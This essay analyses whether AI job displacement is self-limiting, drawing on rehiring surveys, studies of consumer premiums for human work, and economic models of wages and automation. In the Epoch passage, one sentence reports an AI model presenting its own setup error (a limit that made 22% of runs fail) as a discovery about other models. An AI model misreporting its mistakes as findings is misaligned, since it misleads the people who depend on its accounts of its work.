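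The remaining companies kept trying to automate. When McDonald's ended its trial with IBM in 2024, it said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future, and by 2025 it was planning AI drive-throughs with Google's technology. After GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, it moved the technology into driver assistance for its own cars. In 2018, Elon Musk called Tesla's "excessive automation" his mistake, but Tesla has since developed humanoid robots for factory work. One machine that Tesla abandoned could not reliably place fibreglass mats on battery packs. Tesla then found that the cars didn't need the mats, so it didn't need workers to place them either.

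### What the surveys measure

Cases like these can't show how often companies change their minds. Several surveys estimate this, including Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) and Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* describes two more, and the testing company SHL ran another. All the sponsors sell services to employers, and most benefit if employers think AI layoffs are risky.

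| Sponsor and its business | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds (support for laid-off workers), February 2026 | 600 HR staff who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% of companies with AI layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs |
| Robert Half (recruitment), 2026 | Over 2,000 US hiring managers | About 3 in 10 of those who had cut jobs after adopting AI had added them back |
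| Robert Half in Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of those who had cut jobs after adopting AI had added back the same or similar ones |
| Orgvue (workforce-planning software), 2025 | Over 1,000 senior business leaders | 39% had made AI-related cuts, and 55% of these called them a mistake |
| SHL (tests for applicants and staff), mid-2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |

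SHL's result is the least believable. Among its 1,029 American respondents, the share was 19.1%. That is a share of all the employed people in the sample (SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) gives the method), though several headlines reported it as a share of workers whom AI had replaced. The US has roughly 160 million employed people, so 19.1% would be about 30 million. Yet employers cited AI in only 121,401 announced job cuts from January to October 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Joshua Hong quotes. Announced cuts leave out many layoffs, but too few to explain that gap. Many respondents probably counted something milder, such as losing a task to AI and later getting it back.

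The Careerminds survey is more useful because it measured how many jobs came back. Of the companies with AI layoffs, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the jobs, and 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. If the rest refilled less than a quarter, the average company restored between 26% and 60% of the jobs it had cut, so at least 40% had not returned, even in a survey whose sponsor emphasizes regret over the layoffs.

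The same survey is the source of a widely repeated claim that over half of companies regret AI layoffs. Careerminds reports that 54.6% felt the cuts weren't worth it because AI needed more supervision than expected. But that figure accompanies a chart of reasons why layoffs fell short. When Careerminds asked how the replacement had gone, only 12.3% said it had caused more problems than it solved, while 66.1% said AI had successfully replaced some of the roles and 21.4% said it had replaced all of them without trouble.

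Careerminds also found that about half of the companies that rehired did so within six months, and only 2.1% took more than a year. A check this fast would be valuable because legislators usually take years to act. But the survey covered people who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months, so few slower reversals could have appeared in it.

Robert Half found that roughly one company in three restored any jobs, while Careerminds found that roughly two in three restored at least a quarter of them. Robert Half's share is less than half of Careerminds', even though it uses the looser measure. The two firms questioned different people in different ways, and nobody checked the answers against payroll records. Anyone who wants a base rate has to choose between the two figures.

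### Rehiring without an AI failure

Some of these companies rehired for reasons unrelated to AI's performance. In Robert Half's July survey, 39% of the managers who had restored jobs cited growing demand, and about as many cited a need for more supervision than they had expected.

Layoffs blamed on AI may have had other causes. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, reported by the New Jersey business association NJBIA, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main cause in early 2026. If a company blames AI for cuts it made to save money, then rehires when sales recover, a survey could wrongly count the rehiring as an AI failure.

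Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article about bosses who regret AI layoffs, reports that the American software company Syndio laid off staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Some employees it wanted to keep then resigned, and in August it rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist it had let go. Syndio had misjudged how its remaining employees would react, so the rehiring is weak evidence about what AI can do.

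### Why quiet replacement escapes notice

Reversals make better news stories than quiet replacement, especially when the company had boasted about its AI. In the Resume.org survey, 9% of managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, but 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new staff (*The Great Turnover*, 2026). When a company leaves a vacancy unfilled, nobody loses a job, so there is nobody to rehire.

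Suppose a company with 1,000 employees lays off 100 because of AI and later refills 50 of those jobs. Over the same period, another 200 people leave and AI takes over their work. A survey would record that the company reversed half of its AI layoffs, although it has 250 fewer employees. Klarna's workforce shrank from 5,500 to 3,400, and in the week of its widely reported reversal, it told Fortune that it still wasn't replacing most employees who left.

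Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that managers prefer to reverse layoffs quietly because shareholders may have welcomed them. Press reports could therefore miss many reversals as well as most replacements. Researchers could still find a hidden reversal, because it puts a new employee on the payroll, but a job that a company never advertised may leave no record.

### Forecasts that are nearly due

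The research company Gartner predicted in June 2025 that by 2027 half of the organisations planning large cuts to customer service staff would abandon those plans (Gartner, 2025). In February 2026 it added that by 2027 half of the companies that had blamed job cuts on AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles (Gartner, 2026). *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester analysts expect half of AI layoffs to be quietly reversed, with the jobs going offshore or paying less.

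None of these forecasts is easy to check. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* reports that only a fifth of 321 customer service leaders had cut staff because of AI by October 2025. That fits Gartner's first forecast but doesn't test it, since most of the leaders surveyed may never have planned large cuts. Robert Half's figures would put the rehiring rate well below the forecast half, while Careerminds' would put it above. The phrase "different job titles" makes checking harder still, because someone has to decide whether a "customer experience specialist" is doing the old agent's job.

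Forrester's forecast matters most to the workers, because a job that returns in another country doesn't help the person who lost it. Huxiu mentions one worker whose employer rehired them at 40% less pay six weeks after an AI layoff. In SHL's survey, 51% of workers whom employers had asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, but SHL's published figures don't show whether they got one.

### How better AI weakens the loop

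A reversal caused by poor quality should last only while the quality is poor. Suppose a person handles a complaint for $20. AI does it for $2, but each failure costs the company $60 in repairs and lost business. AI is cheaper as long as it fails less than 30% of the time. At a failure rate of 35%, it costs $23 per complaint and the company brings people back. At 25%, it costs $17 and the company lets them go again. (These numbers are invented, but any company that compares the two costs has a threshold like this.)

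Recent tests suggest that AI still falls short of what much office work requires. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements in October 2026, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. A mistake like this is expensive because only someone who understands the work would notice it.

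Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities. Again, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, Kelly Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The best agent scored 75.5% on a different test of banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

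These scores don't show how soon people will lose the work. The last few requirements may be the hardest to meet, and a result that meets most requirements can still need a person to find and fix the rest. Once a better model passes, though, AI failures no longer protect the work, and the change can be quick. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

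Some failures may protect jobs for longer. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that employees do a lot of work outside their job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. An employer that doesn't know about this work can't give it to AI, however capable the model is. But a company can learn from a failed attempt, and its next one will be easier if it has written down what its staff really do.

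### Who would still be there to come back

Bringing workers back requires people who can do the work and procedures they can follow. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks, while the same staff could still carry on. Ford could find engineers with decades of experience, many of them former employees. But in the Careerminds survey, 32.9% of HR staff said their companies had lost critical skills in the layoffs, and 28.1% said the remaining employees couldn't fill the gap.

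The problem gets worse with time. If 10% of a company's 350 former specialists retire or become unavailable each year, about 120 are left after ten years. A company can normally train replacements, but Robert Half warns that AI is taking over the junior tasks on which people used to learn. That creates a loop:

delegation → (−) junior jobs → (+) experienced workers → (+) ability to bring people back → (−) delegation

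The loop has two negative links, so it is reinforcing. A company whose AI fails in 2026 can go back to its experienced workers, but if the same failure happened in 2040, there might be none left to call, and the company would have to repair the AI.

### Data that would show whether reversals last

Researchers could answer much of this question with payroll records that follow each job for about five years after a company gives it to AI. The records would need to show whether the job went back to a person, who got it, where and at what pay, and whether the company cut it again when a better model came out. Companies can also replace workers with AI by leaving vacancies unfilled, and counting those vacancies would show how much these losses offset the jobs that came back.

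To estimate how often AI failures bring workers back, researchers would need a comparison group, because employers rehire after ordinary layoffs too. If companies reversed 30% of AI-related cuts within two years, and companies that hadn't adopted AI reversed 25% of similar cuts, AI failures might explain only about five percentage points of the 30%. If most of the restored jobs then survived two or three new generations of models, companies would probably be keeping people for some reason other than the faults of the early systems.

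## Whether buyers will keep paying more for human work

Customers may want a person to do a job even if AI could do it equally well. Many people pay more for a concert than for a recording, for example. If AI makes most other things cheaper, buyers could spend some of what they save on human work:

delegation → (+) savings on AI-made goods → (+) spending on human work → (+) jobs kept for people → (−) delegation

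Buyers' willingness to pay more for human work creates a balancing loop only if delegation to AI increases spending on human work. If people insisted on human priests and barbers regardless of what AI did, that would limit how much work could be delegated, but it wouldn't counteract delegation more strongly as delegation grew.

### Three reasons to pay more

Suppose a customer would pay $60 for a portrait by a human painter and $40 for one by AI. She might think the human portrait is better. She might dislike the AI label, perhaps because she expects AI art to be poor. Or she might value having a person sit with her and paint what they see.

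Once AI paints as well as people do, quality is no longer a reason to pay more for human work. Buyers' dislike of the AI label will probably fade as they see more good AI art, and it has no effect when they don't know who made something. The only reason likely to last is that buyers value a person's involvement.

Some objections to AI depend on its performance. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations. This rose to 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person, so their objections disappeared for about 40% of the occupations they had wanted to protect. The rest may have stronger protection, but respondents could say a job should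 stay human without paying more for it.

### What people say and what they pay

In many experiments, people rate the same work lower if they think AI made it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested this with poems by AI and by well-known poets. Nature Asia reports that 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Those who believed AI had written a poem gave it lower ratings, even if a human had written it. But people who knew nothing about the authors preferred the AI poems.

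The bias against AI doesn't always help human artists. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which people valued art less if it was labeled as AI-made, but valued human art more highly only when they could compare it with AI art.

Ratings also predict spending poorly. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a story by GPT-4. Half of them believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew AI had. Those who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the ending. The two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents.

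About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them, the label made no significant difference to what they offered. Readers who have already started a story may want to know how it ends regardless of who wrote it, so the label could matter more when people are choosing a book.

Other studies also found little effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), Todasco and Cesare gave 254 people a very short story that was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or left unlabelled. The labels had no reliable effect on enjoyment, although readers thought the stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan for an auction of art prints and poem mugs, cites a 2025 laboratory study whose title reports "consumer indifference between human and AI production".

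Music is a partial exception. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in which listeners preferred AI songs but offered less for them after learning that AI had made them. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. In another of their experiments, an AI label didn't change how people rated electronic dance music. Their article doesn't give how much offers fell, so it is hard to say whether the difference would support many musicians.

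### A market for computer games

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested all three reasons for a premium in an experiment with 1,025 people and real money. Participants designed simple computer games by telling an AI coding agent what to change, with three rounds of edits. AI also designed games by itself, but it had only one attempt and couldn't test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version.

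In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI's games and 37 cents for human designers'. Professionals in creative industries did better than amateurs, but buyers still offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for AI's. Buyers also found the AI games more creative.

Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game made no measurable difference. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for AI games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human games either.

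These results suggest that a "human-made" label may not protect people's jobs, but they don't cover every kind of human work. AI wrote the code for all the games, so buyers were deciding whether to pay for human direction of an AI system. They also never met the designer, whereas a patient who has seen the same nurse for years might care much more about keeping her.

Before seeing AI's ideas, amateur designers predicted that their games would earn 9 cents more than AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. If other workers are equally overconfident, they may see little need to demand limits on AI while they still have the leverage to get them.

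### When buyers can't tell

People often believe that work they like was made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right. Participants judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time.

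Even among the people who disliked AI art most, 47% of the favourites were AI pictures. A buyer like this could pay extra for human art and unknowingly give the money to someone using AI. In the portrait example, a seller who passes off an AI portrait as human work earns an extra $20.

Certificates of human origin could reduce such fraud. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that workers will need them because buyers can't reliably judge a product's origin by looking at it. But checking costs money, which makes human work more expensive. According to the paper, the higher price might attract some buyers who want a status symbol, but nobody has yet systematically documented this effect. Certificates matter less when the buyer can see the worker, as in a restaurant or a hospital.

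A certificate may also protect an artist's name without protecting much human work. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that Christie's *Augmented Intelligence* auction of AI art raised $728,784, of which $277,200 came from one piece by Refik Anadol. Collectors will evidently pay a lot for a well-known person's AI art, so the premium for human work can go to a few famous people who leave much of the making to AI.

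### What has happened in markets

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes research finding that AI increased total sales on a popular image platform but displaced human creators. Any value buyers there placed on human involvement wasn't enough to keep those creators in business.

Supply can grow much faster than demand, though. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI coding agents had increased launches of smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026. Yet the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell. The drop might mean people prefer apps by human programmers, but it could also mean many of the new apps are bad or hard to find.

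Streaming makes it hard for listeners to pay extra for human music even if they want to. Services such as Spotify collected $20.4 billion from recorded music in 2024, according to Friedrichsen and colleagues, and paid about 70% of it to artists and labels in proportion to their streams. If AI songs got 10% of the streams, their makers would receive about $1.4 billion. A subscriber who values human musicians could avoid AI songs only if the service labelled them.

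### How much people might spend on human work

The share of spending that goes to human work depends on how easily buyers switch to AI when human work becomes relatively expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A higher σ means that human work and AI are closer substitutes.

Suppose human goods have a weight of 0.1 in buyers' preferences and AI goods have a weight of 0.9. If p is the price of human goods divided by the price of AI goods, then in a standard model:

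human share of spending = 0.1 × p^(1 − σ) / (0.1 × p^(1 − σ) + 0.9)

When the prices are equal, the human share is 10%. If human goods become 100 times as expensive as AI goods, the share rises to 1/1.9, or about 53%, when σ is 0.5, and falls to 0.001/0.901, or about 0.1%, when σ is 2.

| Relative price of human goods | σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (close substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
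| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 53% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 10% | 0.01% |

If AI goods are poor substitutes for human goods, a hundredfold rise in the relative price of human goods still makes buyers cut back on them, but only to a tenth of the previous amount relative to AI goods. Buyers therefore spend a larger share of their money on human goods. The game experiment suggests that human and AI game designs are close substitutes. Childcare may be different, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) could vary widely between kinds of work.

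In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to human services. He calls them the "relational sector", meaning work whose value depends partly on a person doing it, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. As food became cheaper, people spent more on other things, and workers moved to those industries. Imas thinks AI could cause a similar shift towards human services.

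He cites research that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. The formula above includes only relative prices, so it would understate the human share if richer people wanted more human service. Buyers would need to have incomes for this effect to occur.

Imas also argues that people want things others can't have. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% for human art but only 21% for AI art, apparently because AI art seemed easy to reproduce.

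Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, accepts that a mild preference for human work could in theory keep labour's share of income high. But Trammell doubts it will. One reason is that a play takes up an evening that could be spent on something else, so if AI entertainment became far more enjoyable, people might skip the play even if it were free. He compares this with passengers who prefer a driverless taxi and wouldn't choose a human driver at any price.

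Trammell's other main objection is that AI will help invent new things to buy. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich have long spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet society, now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, spends almost none of its income on them, probably because people have invented so many alternatives. If new products raised the weight of AI goods in the formula from 0.9 to 9, with σ at 0.5 and human goods 100 times more expensive, the human share would fall from 53% back to 10%.

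Imas and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Imas accepts that labour's total share of income may fall and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of rich economies. Trammell's argument is mainly about the long run, so human services could expand for decades before new AI products overtook them.

### How many people could do this work

Imas counts nearly 50 million US jobs in sectors such as education, care and hospitality, about 30% of all jobs. But these include many cooks, cleaners and administrators whom customers never meet. If customers insisted on a person in half of these jobs and AI did everything else, about 25 million people would have work, or 16% of those employed today. Even if people kept all 50 million jobs, these sectors would have to more than triple their workforce to employ everyone who works today.

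Care could employ many more people than performance, because a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, while a singer can entertain millions through a recording. Trammell notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US output, slightly less than mining, and that wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of output.

### Whether a carer or singer gains influence

Workers whose customers prefer a human earn an income, but they don't necessarily gain leverage over institutions. If musicians went on strike, their fans would be disappointed, but the government could still collect taxes and run its army. Buyers might also replace one musician with another. Trammell warns that even if a few top entertainers kept labour's share of income above zero, typical workers' share could still collapse, so influence over the future could be nearly as concentrated as if nobody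 worked.

Teachers and carers seem to be in a stronger position because families depend on them. But a teachers' strike is powerful today partly because parents have to stay home and miss work. If AI did the parents' jobs, the strike would upset families without costing employers much.

Human services would give people more leverage if they became a large part of the economy. If half of all spending went to these services, millions of carers and teachers would pay substantial taxes, and companies would want them as customers. A government would then have a financial reason to keep them healthy and content, although it could also tax the owners of AI directly. This reason would be very weak if only 1% of spending went to human services.

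Customers' preferences also can't protect the jobs that most directly limit a government's power, because customers don't hire judges, tax inspectors or soldiers. People who want humans in those roles have to demand them as voters, while their votes still have an effect.

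## Whether falling wages limit the replacement of workers

Workers whom customers have no special reason to prefer can still compete with AI on price. If companies hand more of their work to AI, the people who lose their jobs look for others, and some accept lower pay. Employers then save less by replacing people:

delegation → (+) people looking for work → (−) wages → (+) savings from using AI → (+) delegation

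Falling wages can limit the replacement of workers, a balancing loop that CitriniResearch and Moosavihaghighi leave out when they treat low wages only as a cause of further harm. The loop doesn't depend on new laws, unions or sympathetic customers, so it could keep working even if institutions no longer needed people. But wages might have to fall a very long way before replacement slowed.

### A wage that follows the price of AI

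The break-even cost is the price at which AI costs the same as a human worker for the same task. Suppose AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $20, including the cost of checking it, and this price halves every year. An employer who cares only about cost will replace the bookkeeper unless her pay falls as fast.

| Time | AI's cost for an hour's worth of work | Most she can earn in 2,000 hours |
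|---|---|---|
| Now | $20 | $40,000 |
| After one year | $10 | $20,000 |
| After two years | $5 | $10,000 |
| After three years | $2.50 | $5,000 |

After three years a worker could still have a full-time job, and the unemployment rate might not have changed, but she would have lost seven-eighths of her income.

In practice the worker would probably lose the job first. AI's cost drops below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour after about a year and a half, and after that no employer could legally pay her little enough to compete with it. She could move to work that AI still does badly or expensively, but other people would do the same and push down pay there too.

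Lower prices would offset some of the lost pay. If everything she buys also became seven-eighths cheaper, $2.50 would buy what $20 does now. But AI can't make more land, so her rent might not fall much.

A worker might keep her job if her wage fell to the cost of using AI instead, but she would have little bargaining power, because her employer could replace her during a strike at no extra expense. Falling wages can therefore protect employment without protecting human leverage.

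### New tasks for people

Wages needn't fall so far if cheap labour encourages companies to find new uses for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, model an economy in which research can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for workers. Automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages new tasks:

share of work automated → (−) wages → (−) new tasks for people → (−) share of work automated

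This loop has three minus signs, so it is balancing, but it stabilises the economy only under certain conditions. If capital (machines, buildings and computers) is cheap enough compared with wages in the long run, companies in the model end up automating everything.

New tasks have made up for most automation in the past. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced demand for corporate librarians but created work for web designers. But in *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attribute slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

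A new task also helps workers only if AI can't do it as cheaply. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a new task usually combines old skills. For instance, writing instructions for AI systems was a new task, but it consists of deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI could do every part of a new task, companies could automate it as soon as they invented it.

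### Wages that rise before they collapse

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. The tasks depend on one another, so automating some can make the rest more valuable. For example, if AI designs buildings cheaply, customers may order more buildings and builders' pay may rise. But if AI takes over too many tasks, too many people compete for the few tasks left.

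Investment helps workers, because more machines and computers increase the demand for tasks that only people can do. The researchers describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. At the start of their simulations, machines can do about 61% of tasks. Their formula gives the following wages, with the starting wage set at 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
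|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

With enough investment, wages are higher when machines can do 70% of tasks than when they can do 61%, but they then fall most of the way to their minimum before machines can do every task. Workers might reasonably see the early rise as proof that AI is good for them.

The paper simulates four scenarios:

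| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year nine |

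After the collapse in the two AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. At that rate, output would grow about fivefold in a decade.

In this model, everyone works at whatever wage the market offers, and wages fall until a person costs no more than a machine. The wage loop therefore prevents all unemployment, but workers still lose almost two-thirds of their starting pay. Falling wages also don't slow the improvement of AI, because the model sets the rate of improvement in advance.

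The researchers find that society could prevent the collapse by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judging and priesthood, even when machines could do them. Slowing automation could also raise wages substantially, but would sacrifice a growing share of output.

### Paying people for the computing power they save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. He assumes that AI can do all useful work but that computing power is limited at any given time, so whatever is used for one job is unavailable for another. An employer would therefore pay a person up to the value of the computing power they save. If replacing an accountant for an hour took computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, the accountant could earn up to $30 an hour.

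Restrepo also argues that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI, where they produced and traded with one another as they do now. If the wider economy paid them less in total than they would earn that way, moving some of them to the zone would increase total output, which can't happen if markets already use everyone efficiently. Individual workers could still lose badly, since the argument covers only the total.

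Restrepo's argument seems to contradict the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. The two probably differ because his argument holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but people in the zone would also need land, energy and equipment. In Korinek and Suh's model, the return on capital roughly triples by the time wages have collapsed, so people in the zone would struggle to afford their old machines. Restrepo accepts that other scarce resources weaken his argument, though he expects AI to increase the supply of some of them.

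Even if wages didn't fall, workers' share of national income would shrink towards zero as computing power grew. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, so today's computers would match at most about 100,000 brains. But he cites another estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion brains would add less than a trillionth of a trillionth to that.

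If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes "we would not be missed", which is what the title of his paper refers to.

If computing power is the main constraint on automation, Restrepo expects companies to automate gradually and wages to move smoothly. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, pay in an occupation could drop suddenly once AI can do the last part of the job. A sudden drop would be harder on workers, but it might provoke a stronger public response.

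### Why companies automate more than is good for them

Layoffs also leave companies with fewer customers. In CitriniResearch's scenario, this leads to a spiral of layoffs and falling sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that companies wouldn't stop even if they could see this coming, because each company keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in sales.

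Suppose an industry has seven equal companies. An hour of work costs $20 from a person and $6 from AI, so automating it saves $14. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, leaving a loss of $14. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $7 in sales. The company that automated the work bears only a seventh of this loss, or $1, so it gains $13 before the cost of fitting AI into its operations. Its competitors lose the other $6.

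With the paper's illustrative settings, each of the seven companies automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all profit most if each stopped at 35%. An agreement to stop there would be hard to maintain because any company could gain by breaking it.

Lower wages reduce the savings from automation, but they don't make companies take their competitors' losses into account. The table applies the paper's formula to lower wages, with AI still costing $6.

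| Hourly wage | Share of tasks each company automates | Most profitable share for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 65% | 35% |
| $12 | 27% | 9% |
| $8 | 8% | 0% |
| $6.32 | 0% | 0% |

The wage loop slows automation and eventually stops it, but only after wages have fallen by 68%, to within 32 cents of AI's price. The researchers call this "a Pyrrhic resolution" because customers then have jobs but are still poor.

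Of the policies considered, only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. In the example, a tax of $6 an hour would make each company pay for the sales its competitors lose. A basic income would help people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change any company's reason to automate.

The size of the problem depends on how owners spend their profits and how much displaced workers earn in their next jobs. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, each company would still automate 61% of its tasks, far above the 35% that would be most profitable. But if displaced workers found better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the effect may still be too small to detect, and suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs.

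### A simulation of Australia

*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) used system dynamics to estimate how AI might affect incomes in Australia. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*.

The model has four stocks: the population, the number of unemployed or underemployed people, the rate at which people join them, and capital per unit of labour. As capital per unit of labour grows, more people lose work or hours, and this also pushes down wages. Productivity also rises, which makes some goods cheaper. A consumption index combines the two effects to measure how much an average person can buy.

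Capital per unit of labour grew by about 1.8% a year from 1995 to 2023. The researchers compared a future in which this rate continues with three in which AI raises it. The table gives median results for mid-2050.

| Annual growth in capital per unit of labour | Disposable income per person | Consumption index | People without enough work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% lower | 8% lower | 37% more |
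| 7% | 26% lower | 21% lower | 98% more |
| 10% | 32% lower | 28% lower | 137% more |

The study's main figures come from the middle scenario. The researchers varied the least certain assumptions across 200 runs, and 95% of the results fell between 20.6% and 31.8% for the loss of income and between 13.6% and 28.3% for the loss of consumption. These ranges don't cover the possibility that the model's structure is wrong.

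New jobs help, but perhaps only temporarily. With 7% growth and job creation at six times the usual rate, consumption first rises above the level it would have reached without faster automation, then falls below it.

In a separate test with 11% growth, job creation would have to rise at least 10.8-fold to prevent a fall over 20 years in disposable income, according to the published abstract, or in consumption, according to the body of the 2024 version. The multiple is large partly because the starting number is small. With the model's initial values, new jobs give about 31,000 people a year enough work, so a 10.8-fold increase would raise that to about 330,000.

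The 2024 version's equations contain only two balancing loops, and neither slows the adoption of AI. In one, the number of people without enough work moves towards a level set by the other variables, closing about a fifth of the gap each year. In the other, some of these people die, which reduces their number slightly.

The model includes falling wages but leaves out the wage loop, in which cheaper labour would slow investment in AI. If the share of people without enough work doubles, average disposable income falls by about 20%, but companies continue to invest in AI at the same rate. The researchers' scenarios suggest that if cheaper labour slowed the growth of capital per unit of labour from 7% to 4% a year, the loss of income would be about 13% instead of 26%.

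The model also lacks the recession spiral described as a risk in the study. Lower consumption doesn't reduce sales, investment or jobs in the equations, so the spiral is a hypothesis about what might follow from the results. Adding it could worsen the outcome, while adding the wage loop could improve it. The 26% figure therefore shows what would happen if companies kept automating at a fixed pace regardless of wages or sales.

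### What the US labour market shows so far

US job figures for late 2026 don't look like mass replacement. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force.

Over the year, the labour force shrank by a million. If they had all stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would be noticeably higher, at about 4.6%, but people leave the labour force for many reasons, including retirement. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* that economists think the country may now need almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady.

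Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. A fall in real pay fits the wage loop, but it is weak evidence that AI is responsible. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

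The layoffs attributed to AI by employers that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted from January to October 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of US jobs, though this leaves out vacancies that companies never fill.

National averages could also hide a problem among young people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 working paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen as an early sign that AI is disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. Young people are a good group to study for signs of the wage loop, because employers can lower pay more easily for new recruits than for existing employees.

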